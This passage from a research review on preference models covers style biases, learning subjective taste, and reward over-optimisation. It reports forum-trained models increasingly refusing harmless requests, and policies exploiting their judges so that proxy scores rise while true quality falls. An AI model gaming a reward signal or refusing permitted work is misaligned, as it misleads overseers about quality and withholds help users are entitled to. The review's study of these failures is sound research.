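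Increasing the training data from 3 million to 15 million pairs still brought no improvement, even with style control. So style can explain why a larger model seemed no better, but not why more data didn't help. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum users and the test raters also disagree about qualities other than style.

Style preferences do not easily explain the flat curve on HelpSteer2, because controlling for style barely changed the results. *HelpSteer2* reports that helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity ratings and 0.08 with character count, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 in the dataset's first edition. Wang and colleagues attribute the stable results to the strict annotation process. Since the raters hardly rewarded length, a model that did not account for it would not score much worse.

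HelpSteer2 also allows a more direct test of the cancelling argument, because its annotators rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. As training progressed, the forum models' loss rose on complexity and verbosity, which fits the argument. But if those changes were hiding better judgement of content, the improvement should have appeared in the correctness ratings. Wang and colleagues report that results for correctness, helpfulness and coherence were closely consistent. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so little else in the helpfulness ratings could cancel an improvement on correctness.

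However, the annotators may not judge correctness the way a checker would. The HelpSteer2 team removed programming prompts because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. A good overall impression of an answer can also raise every rating it gets. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that splitting an evaluation into several qualities made AI judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. People may find it hard to rate one quality without being influenced by the others.

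The style comparison also weakens overconfidence as an explanation. Even without style control, Wang and colleagues set only β to zero and refitted α, which is the correction mentioned earlier. The subjective curves still showed no improvement with more data. Refitting α would have removed uniform overconfidence, but one constant per test set can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of prompt and too cautious on others.

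The effect of style also seems too small to explain all the missing accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter forum model matched about 63% of Arena votes, while an 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* matched 70.6%. The largest gain from style control among the 12 preference models was 3.0 points, less than half the gap between those two models.

### Do people like long answers, or do models?

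The style explanation assumes that raters favour length more than the preference model does. Experiments that change one feature of an answer at a time often show the opposite. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For length, it padded a concise answer with redundant phrases. Because rewriting can change other things too, the researchers had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer back into a plain one and compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the human label.

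The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning, across the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a preference model. AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

People who dislike padding may still like a longer answer that explains more, and Arena votes reflect both preferences. A forum model that comes to favor length less could therefore match people's dislike of padding better but their liking for detail worse. Style control can't separate these effects because it counts useful and wasted tokens alike.

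List formatting shows how a mild human preference can become a strong one in a model. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. Some of this exaggeration is expected, as in the phi example, because a model that always picks the likelier winner will favor a feature more consistently than annotators do. The researchers reduced the exaggeration by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. This cut disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and left average RewardBench scores essentially unchanged, but it slightly increased disagreement about lists and flattery.

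AI judges may be more sensitive to formatting than people are. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI judges compared answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. These results make style a more plausible influence on benchmarks with AI labels, such as RMB, than on HelpSteer2, but they do not measure the bias of the GPT-4 version that labelled RMB.

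*Style Over Substance* found that human raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A preference model that learned to penalise factual errors more heavily would agree less with these raters.

### Qualities that style control leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled only for length and Markdown, and that emotional and cultural preferences are harder to capture. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* has since added controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking, based on human comparisons, that controls for loading time as well as length and Markdown. Loading time is not part of the text, so a preference model cannot learn its effect on a vote.

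Different groups of raters can also want opposite things. Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in two other preference datasets prefer answers without them. They also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Refusals could be a second source of conflict on Chatbot Arena, because the forum models increasingly favoured refusing harmless requests late in training. If so, the loss should rise on Arena pairs in which exactly one answer is a refusal, and fall, or at least rise less, on the rest.

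Researchers could run a similar test for length, without fitted weights, by plotting the loss on only the Arena pairs whose answers are almost equally long. If voters' taste for length were hiding progress, the curve should fall. It might well stay flat, because voters may still be judging more than content when length is equal. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 benchmark of writing preferences, neutralised signals of objective quality, and preference models with 27 billion parameters still did worse than ones with 7 billion.

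## Do models trained directly on subjective judgements improve with scale?

*WorldPM* measured transfer to other groups of raters when it found flat curves for subjective judgements. If poor transfer caused the plateau, a model trained and tested on the same group's judgements should keep improving with scale. If taste has too little pattern to learn, that model should plateau too.

Some earlier results favour the transfer explanation, because larger models and more data improved accuracy at predicting both the choices of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers and held-out forum votes.

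The choice of forum mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The StackExchange version matched 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, but the Reddit version matched only 55.1%. A model trained on StackExchange's mathematics board alone matched 62.9%, so narrowing the topics did not reduce accuracy. The qualities that voters reward and the noise in their votes seem to matter more than the topics they discuss.

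But helpfulness ratings and StackExchange votes both depend partly on whether an answer is right. Stories and pictures are a harder test.

### Stories and the readers who voted on them

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community whose members write short stories in response to prompts and vote on them. Each pair has two human-written stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. Because earlier stories have longer to collect votes, the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with only a small difference in votes.

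The longer story had won 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so a model could have scored 65% by always picking the longer one. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which lowered the score from that strategy to 50%. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given only written instructions to judge the stories agreed with the votes 58% of the time. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, agreed 78% of the time. The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Training on about 44,000 labels from the right community therefore improved agreement more than switching to a much stronger general model did.

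The trained model was probably doing more than detecting mistakes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losing ones felt dry. Some losing stories had bad grammar or incoherent plots, but these faults were not typical.

The effect of model size was uneven. Generative judges, which write their verdict as text, did not improve significantly with size when they gave only the verdict. Those that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict started lower but improved steadily with size, reaching 74%. Among Bradley-Terry models, the choice of underlying language model made a noticeable difference, particularly at 3 billion parameters and below.

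More data from the same site didn't always help either. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on two larger, less carefully filtered sets of story pairs, and it did worse with both than with the 43,827 curated pairs. With 395,000 pairs filtered without accounting for posting times, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs filtered to account for posting times but not length, it levelled off at about 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories.

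These plateaus are a reason for caution about the forum curves in *WorldPM*. All the voters came from the same community, so differences in taste between groups can't explain the plateaus. The looser labels also reflected exposure and length, which the test was designed to exclude. A model trained on labels derived from people's votes in one way can therefore fail on labels derived from the same people's votes in another way.

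The researchers also tested their model on different readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers in the US and UK preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. That is better than chance but much lower than the 78% on Reddit votes, even though the crowdworkers were comparing the model's highest- and lowest-rated stories.

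Differences in taste may explain only part of the drop. AI systems, rather than people, wrote these stories. Each crowdworker's choice also counted separately, and individual choices are harder to predict than a Reddit score, which pools many votes.

### Removing correctness and length

*Beyond Correctness* tried to remove objective differences from the start. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, including poetry, fiction and advertising. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the original texts because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

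Four preference models with the usual single-score design averaged 52.7% on these pairs. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts this with 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench and concludes that current models mostly learn to detect errors.

Removing the easy cues would lower accuracy even if the model stayed the same. Suppose half the pairs in a test contain a flawed answer, which the model identifies 95% of the time. In the other half, the choice is purely a matter of taste, and the model is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy is 75% on the full test and 55% without the pairs with flawed answers. The 42-point gap between RewardBench and the writing benchmark doesn't isolate this effect, because the two tests also have different prompts and judges.

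The pairs also differed in length, despite the claim that they were matched for it. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians, 962 and 792, are closer, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference in averages.

RM-Mistral-7B clearly beat chance, although the average across models was 52.7%. It matched 62.6% of the 1,200 English labels, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The largest swings between genres mean little, however. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%, but nearly all the accuracies in that column are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that it contains about 11 pairs.

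None of the models had trained on these annotators' choices, so the benchmark measures transfer. Its low scores show that models learn little about this kind of creative quality from general preference data. The scores can't show whether a model could learn it from suitable examples.

The benchmark is also weak evidence about model size. Its finding that a 27-billion-parameter model did no better than smaller ones relies partly on a row of English results that looks like a copying error, because nine of its ten columns match those of a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. On the Chinese pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored 52.0%, but the two started from different language models.

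In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models for the kind of judgement they tested. Their benchmark has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Eight existing preference models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. The lowest score is far enough below chance to suggest that the model had learned preferences opposed to the benchmark's. One cause may be that existing models tended to favour AI-written stories over human-written ones.

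After training on about 100,000 story pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the same model prompted as a judge. A Llama model of the same size went from 24.3% to 61.4%.

These gains show that models can learn the benchmark's standard, but that standard isn't purely the taste of human readers. Four AI systems ranked most of the test stories, and people then checked the rankings. People ranked stories themselves only when the systems strongly disagreed. AI systems also labelled more than half the training pairs. For about 30,000 other pairs, Xia and colleagues assumed that a human story was better than an AI rewrite of it, and they checked this on 20 samples.

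### Pictures

Image preference models offer better comparisons of model size. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons between images for the same text prompt. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair that the team labelled itself, and of these pairs, the team trained only on those with very high agreement. It trained three models under the same conditions: CLIP, an older system that matches images to text, and two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a language model that also reads images.

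| Test set | CLIP | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3, from the same collection as the training data | 63.5% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| HPDv2, an earlier collection that HPDv3 extends | 82.3% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| PickScore | 63.9% | 63.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageReward | 62.4% | 57.9% | 66.8% |

The larger Qwen model scored 10.6 points higher than the smaller one on new pairs from its own collection and also did better on the other three sets. Two sizes are not enough to show what curve the improvement follows. The smaller Qwen model did worse than CLIP on three of the four sets, so a newer kind of model was not enough on its own to improve the results.

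In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model at five sizes. The model takes two images and a list of criteria, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether one image is better. They tested it on 2,500 held-out pairs from their own data and more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets.

| Parameters | Held-out pairs from the training collection | Pairs from public datasets |
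|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% |

Accuracy rose by about 12 to 14 points across the full range of model sizes, but it fell by 4 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters. That drop is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test pairs, since the standard error is about 1 point. It could still come from differences between training runs, because the results give only one figure per model size.

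Neither project separates beauty from accuracy. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to make one choice based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. The criteria Wu and colleagues describe mostly concern whether the image matches the prompt, and they leave aesthetics for future work. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a dog with white ears, and the better picture wins because the other dog's ears are black, which is closer to an objective check than to a judgement of taste.

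A model can learn an average idea of beauty and apply it even when the user wants something else. *Position* (2025), a critique of training image models towards a universal standard of beauty, tested preference models on prompts that called for a wider range of aesthetics. The models chose poorly, and the one from *HPSv3* sometimes did worse than chance. Most also did worse than the CLIP and BLIP models they were built on, so the prompts weren't too complicated for the underlying models to understand. Preference training seems to have made the preference models worse at recognising when somebody wanted something unconventional.

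### Size, data and type of model

These studies suggest that general models struggle with subjective judgements more likely because their training transfers poorly than because taste can't be learned. Models trained on the relevant judgements did much better than general ones, both on Reddit stories and on pairs with partly artificial labels. Zhu and colleagues' results with professional designers support this too. But the evidence that models trained this way improve steadily with scale is less consistent.

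The evidence is best for model size. It comes from the image results and from Wang and colleagues, who trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three public preference datasets without first training them on forum data. The table compares these models' style-controlled accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes with their average on the five correctness sets built by Frick and colleagues.

| Training data | Arena votes, 7 billion | Arena votes, 72 billion | Correctness, 7 billion | Correctness, 72 billion |
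|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 65.1% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 73.5% |

The larger model was better at predicting Arena votes in all three cases, by 1.4 to 2.0 points. On correctness, its advantage was 1.1 points with the smallest dataset and 5.2 with the largest. Larger models therefore help with subjective votes too, but when there is plenty of training data, they help less than they do on correctness. Noise in the Arena votes could explain part of the difference.

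There is less evidence about the effect of dataset size. The three datasets in the table differ in content as well as size, so the higher scores in the bottom row may come from better or more relevant pairs. Results on helpfulness choices and forum votes improved steadily with more comparisons from the same population, but both kinds of label reflect more than taste. On the Reddit stories, where the judgements are clearly about taste, a small curated dataset beat far larger ones.

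Some of what the forum models learned carried over to other raters. When Wang and colleagues trained on the same three datasets but started from the finished forum model instead of an ordinary language model, accuracy on Arena votes rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The later training may have corrected some of what the model had learned from the forum and kept the parts that were useful. That would fit the symbol-ordering experiment by Askell and colleagues, in which a model first had to unlearn parts of another ranking.

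Results conflict on how much the type of model matters. *Beyond Correctness* reports a large advantage for explicit reasoning, because one generative model with 7 billion parameters reached 81.8% on the English pairs. But another generative model of the same size, from the same series, scored only 56.8%, and its 14-billion-parameter version scored 62.5%, about the same as the best single-score model. The underlying language model or its earlier training must explain much of the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

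On the Reddit stories, Bradley-Terry models and generative judges tied at 78%, and writing out the reasoning first lowered accuracy. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), however, reports that a 7-billion-parameter generative judge scored 64.5% on expert-labelled stories, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model. These comparisons don't show that subjective preferences generally need a particular model design.

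### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have fitted scaling curves to subjective and objective labels under the same protocol. Such a study could use prompts that allow both kinds of label, for example requests for a short program with an explanation. Several language models would answer each prompt, and tests would show which programs work. Each objective pair would contain a working program and a broken one. Each subjective pair would contain two working programs, and a fixed panel of raters would choose the answer they preferred. The panel would also judge some objective pairs to measure how often raters recognise the working program.

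The researchers would then train separate preference models on each type of label. They would use at least five model sizes from one family and training sets of perhaps 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 pairs, with several runs at each combination. They would test every model on new pairs judged by both the original panel and a second panel with a different background.

The subjective test pairs would need repeated labels. Collecting ten judgements on each of 5,000 pairs would show how much the panel disagrees, and asking some raters to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would separate lasting tastes from inconsistency. With one label for each training pair, the first panel would make about 300,000 subjective judgements. This is expensive but not unrealistic, given that Ma and colleagues had at least nine people judge each pair they labelled.

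If poor transfer explains the flat curves, the loss should keep falling on the first panel's choices but level off or rise on the second panel's. If disagreement is the main limit, the loss on the first panel's choices should soon approach the floor implied by the repeated labels. If that loss levels off well above the floor, even for the largest models and datasets, it would mean that the panel has consistent tastes that these models can't learn from the text.

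The fitted constants would also show whether the two kinds of preference scale differently. Subjective labels might have a higher irreducible loss, E, but the same exponents for model size and data as objective labels. The reducible loss would then fall at the same rate for both, even though the raw curve for subjective labels looked flatter. Smaller exponents for subjective labels would mean that models need more data or more parameters to learn taste.

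## Does a more accurate preference model train a better system?

Developers care about static accuracy mainly because they will use the preference model to train a policy or select its answers. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy's answers soon differ from those in any fixed test set. If the preference model overrates some bad answers, those become more common too, and the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

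*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of best-of-N selection in which a small preference model chose among a language model's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it chose "A sponge". From 100 it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while a much larger model, used in place of human judgement, scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. Results for a single riddle are erratic, though. From 30,000 candidates the small model chose an answer about potholes, which the larger model rated slightly above the sponge.

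### The gold-evaluator experiments

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human judges with a gold evaluator, a preference model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% for testing, and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold evaluator to score the results.

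They plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, K. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. If every answer the new policy gives is ten times likelier than before, K is ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-N, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 1,000 candidates gives a K of 5.9. With d as the square root of K, the gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

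Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and returns to zero when d is 5. If β is 0.1 instead, the peak gain doubles to 2.5.

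Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, though few scaling laws are tested this way. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate preference model. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted those results about equally well.

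Larger preference models did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and β fell, so the main benefit of a larger model was that the policy could move further before its quality declined. More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but the constants showed no clear trend as the amount of data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than guessing. New data helped more than repetition. Making four passes through 2,000 comparisons instead of one reduced the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

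Gao and colleagues suspected that two preference models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could use a preference model's test loss to predict how useful it would be. However, their preference models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold evaluator.

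They also discuss why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent random noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For quality to fall, the link between score and quality has to change as the policy changes. A preference model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure causes most of the decline.

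A common safeguard is to penalize K during training. In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much more data helps

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three researchers at MIT, supplies the missing relationship with data. In their theory, the highest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

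√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the largest divergence the developer allows.

The idea comes from picking the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. For large numbers of draws, this average grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A policy with a divergence limit of K can do about as well as one that picks the best of e^K answers, which gives the √K part. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in the theory, give no information about any others. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best of those 2M answers. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

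Suppose data is the limit and a developer goes from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000. The logarithm doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain grows by a factor of √2, an increase of about 41%. If K is the limit, the extra data adds nothing unless the developer also lets the policy move further.

The 1.41 figure is based on the assumption that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The full theory replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 in 100, the relevant number of comparisons rises from 10 to 10,000 and the gain doubles. The value of p also affects when data becomes the limit. Best-of-256 selection has a K of 4.5, so with p = 1 the simple formula implies that about 95 comparisons are enough, which is hard to believe for a real system. The law is therefore more useful for describing the shape of the curve than for deciding how many comparisons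 to buy.

To test the shape, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, generated 600 answers to each and formed up to 300,000 pairs. They tried best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N.

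| Formula for the effect of data | Variation explained, 0.6-billion model with clean labels |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They separate √(ln M) from ln M less well, because each fit has a free starting value and slope, and the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the curves meet at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted the larger models better by a statistically significant margin. When the researchers added random errors that changed a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better. The factor of 1.41 comes only from the theory, because curves with a free starting value do not imply it.

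The theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve. The gold scores for four sample prompts were somewhat lopsided, so the fit does not seem to require an exact bell curve. The experiments used only selection from a fixed pool and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, without human preferences or actual policy training. A developer without a gold evaluator would also struggle to find the peak of these curves.

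### When does static accuracy predict the result?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a preference model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten preference models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical rankings. Models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

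Accuracy predicted the trained policy's quality somewhat better when each test prompt had five answers instead of two. For reinforcement learning, testing whether the preference model could tell very good answers from middling ones also helped, probably because a policy in training soon stops producing bad answers. Calibration error, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, predicted almost nothing about the policy, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Overconfidence can therefore worsen a preference model's test loss without indicating much about the policy it will train.

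Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a preference model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when the model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, because training then barely favours one answer over another. In the theorem, the minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

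They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a public preference model as the gold evaluator. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and made an artificial sixth by compressing the gold evaluator's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

| Preference model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
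|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true quality more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across all six models, improvement after one pass of training had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These numbers do not mean that accuracy is usually harmful, because there were only six models and one was built to break the link. Razin and colleagues note that an inaccurate preference model is more likely to cause over-optimisation over longer training. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate preference model is always the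 best choice, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

The third row is closer to what a developer might meet in practice. A model trained only on the public dataset scores very well on a test drawn from that dataset, but it is much worse at judging the answers it will have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that training a policy with such models worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing preference models on the policy's own answers. The difference may come from how each group made its preference models worse. Random label errors probably damage a model's judgement of all kinds of answers, while training on answers unlike the policy's damages it mainly on the policy's own answers.

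Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public preference models, and the preference model that worked best depended on the policy. A leaderboard that gives each preference model one score can't show this.

Some evidence is more favourable to static tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark, which uses new and harder prompts, is highly correlated with how well preference models perform when used for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the other findings, because accuracy can rank models fairly well across a range from poor to excellent and still fail to show which of two good ones is better.

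*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, which had comparable scores on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the scores the judges gave rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's results collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter preference model led the policy to give ever longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable and produced a better policy. That policy also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, though results on code hardly changed. Benchmark accuracy tracked the quality of the preference models overall, but a higher score did not guarantee a better policy.

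Researchers have proposed better tests than plain accuracy. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes a finding that pessimistic measures, which emphasize a preference model's weak spots, predict results better than averages do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few help, and it weights errors by the damage they do. The weighted measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

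### Judges of creative writing

Most of these experiments used general prompts, many of which have right answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied short stories. Its gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on about 21,000 of the Reddit story pairs from *LitBench*, and it matched 79% of the votes on held-out pairs. The study used this evaluator to relabel story pairs, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels.

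Some judges were trained to imitate the correct verdicts and picked the better story directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. Each judge was then used to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

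The judges that reasoned first had higher static accuracy at every size, but the judges that answered directly trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge at its policy's peak, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
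| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. But the intervals account only for chance in the recorded comparisons, and would probably be wider if they included repeated training runs.

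Over-optimisation is clear in one of these runs, where a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. Training the judge for longer could also lead to a worse policy. A reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge saved later at 82.3%.

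Judge size helped more reliably than static accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best direct judge had 14 billion parameters, so the benefit continued well beyond the policy's size, though among reasoning judges the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a direct judge's size adds 136 Elo points and doubling the policy's size adds 176. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six constants fitted to only 16 results, and they present it as a description of their data.

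The comparison does not show that reasoning makes a judge less useful for training, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold evaluator answers directly, so it may share weaknesses with the direct judges that it would not share with the reasoning judges.

A check with another judge gives this worry some support. Raychev and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter language model compare the best stories from two of the settings, which used a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. It chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, a result they call inconclusive. The Elo leads in those settings were 135 and 269 points, so a judge that agreed with the gold evaluator should have chosen them in about 60 comparisons, or 75%. The upper end of the check's 95% interval is only 63%. The check therefore gives little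 reason to think the direct judges' advantage is as large as the gold evaluator's ratings suggest.

Another reason for doubt is that, in the setting where the policy and the direct judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A person who read twenty of them would notice at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect the repetition. If both stories start with the same line, the opening can't affect the judge's choice.

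### When no checker exists

Over-optimisation also affects tasks with right answers, but there a developer can detect it easily. If a policy writes code, the developer can run tests on its latest programs every few hundred steps and stop training when the pass rate falls while the preference model's score keeps rising. *R-Align* could detect the collapse because it used tests that did not depend on the judge.

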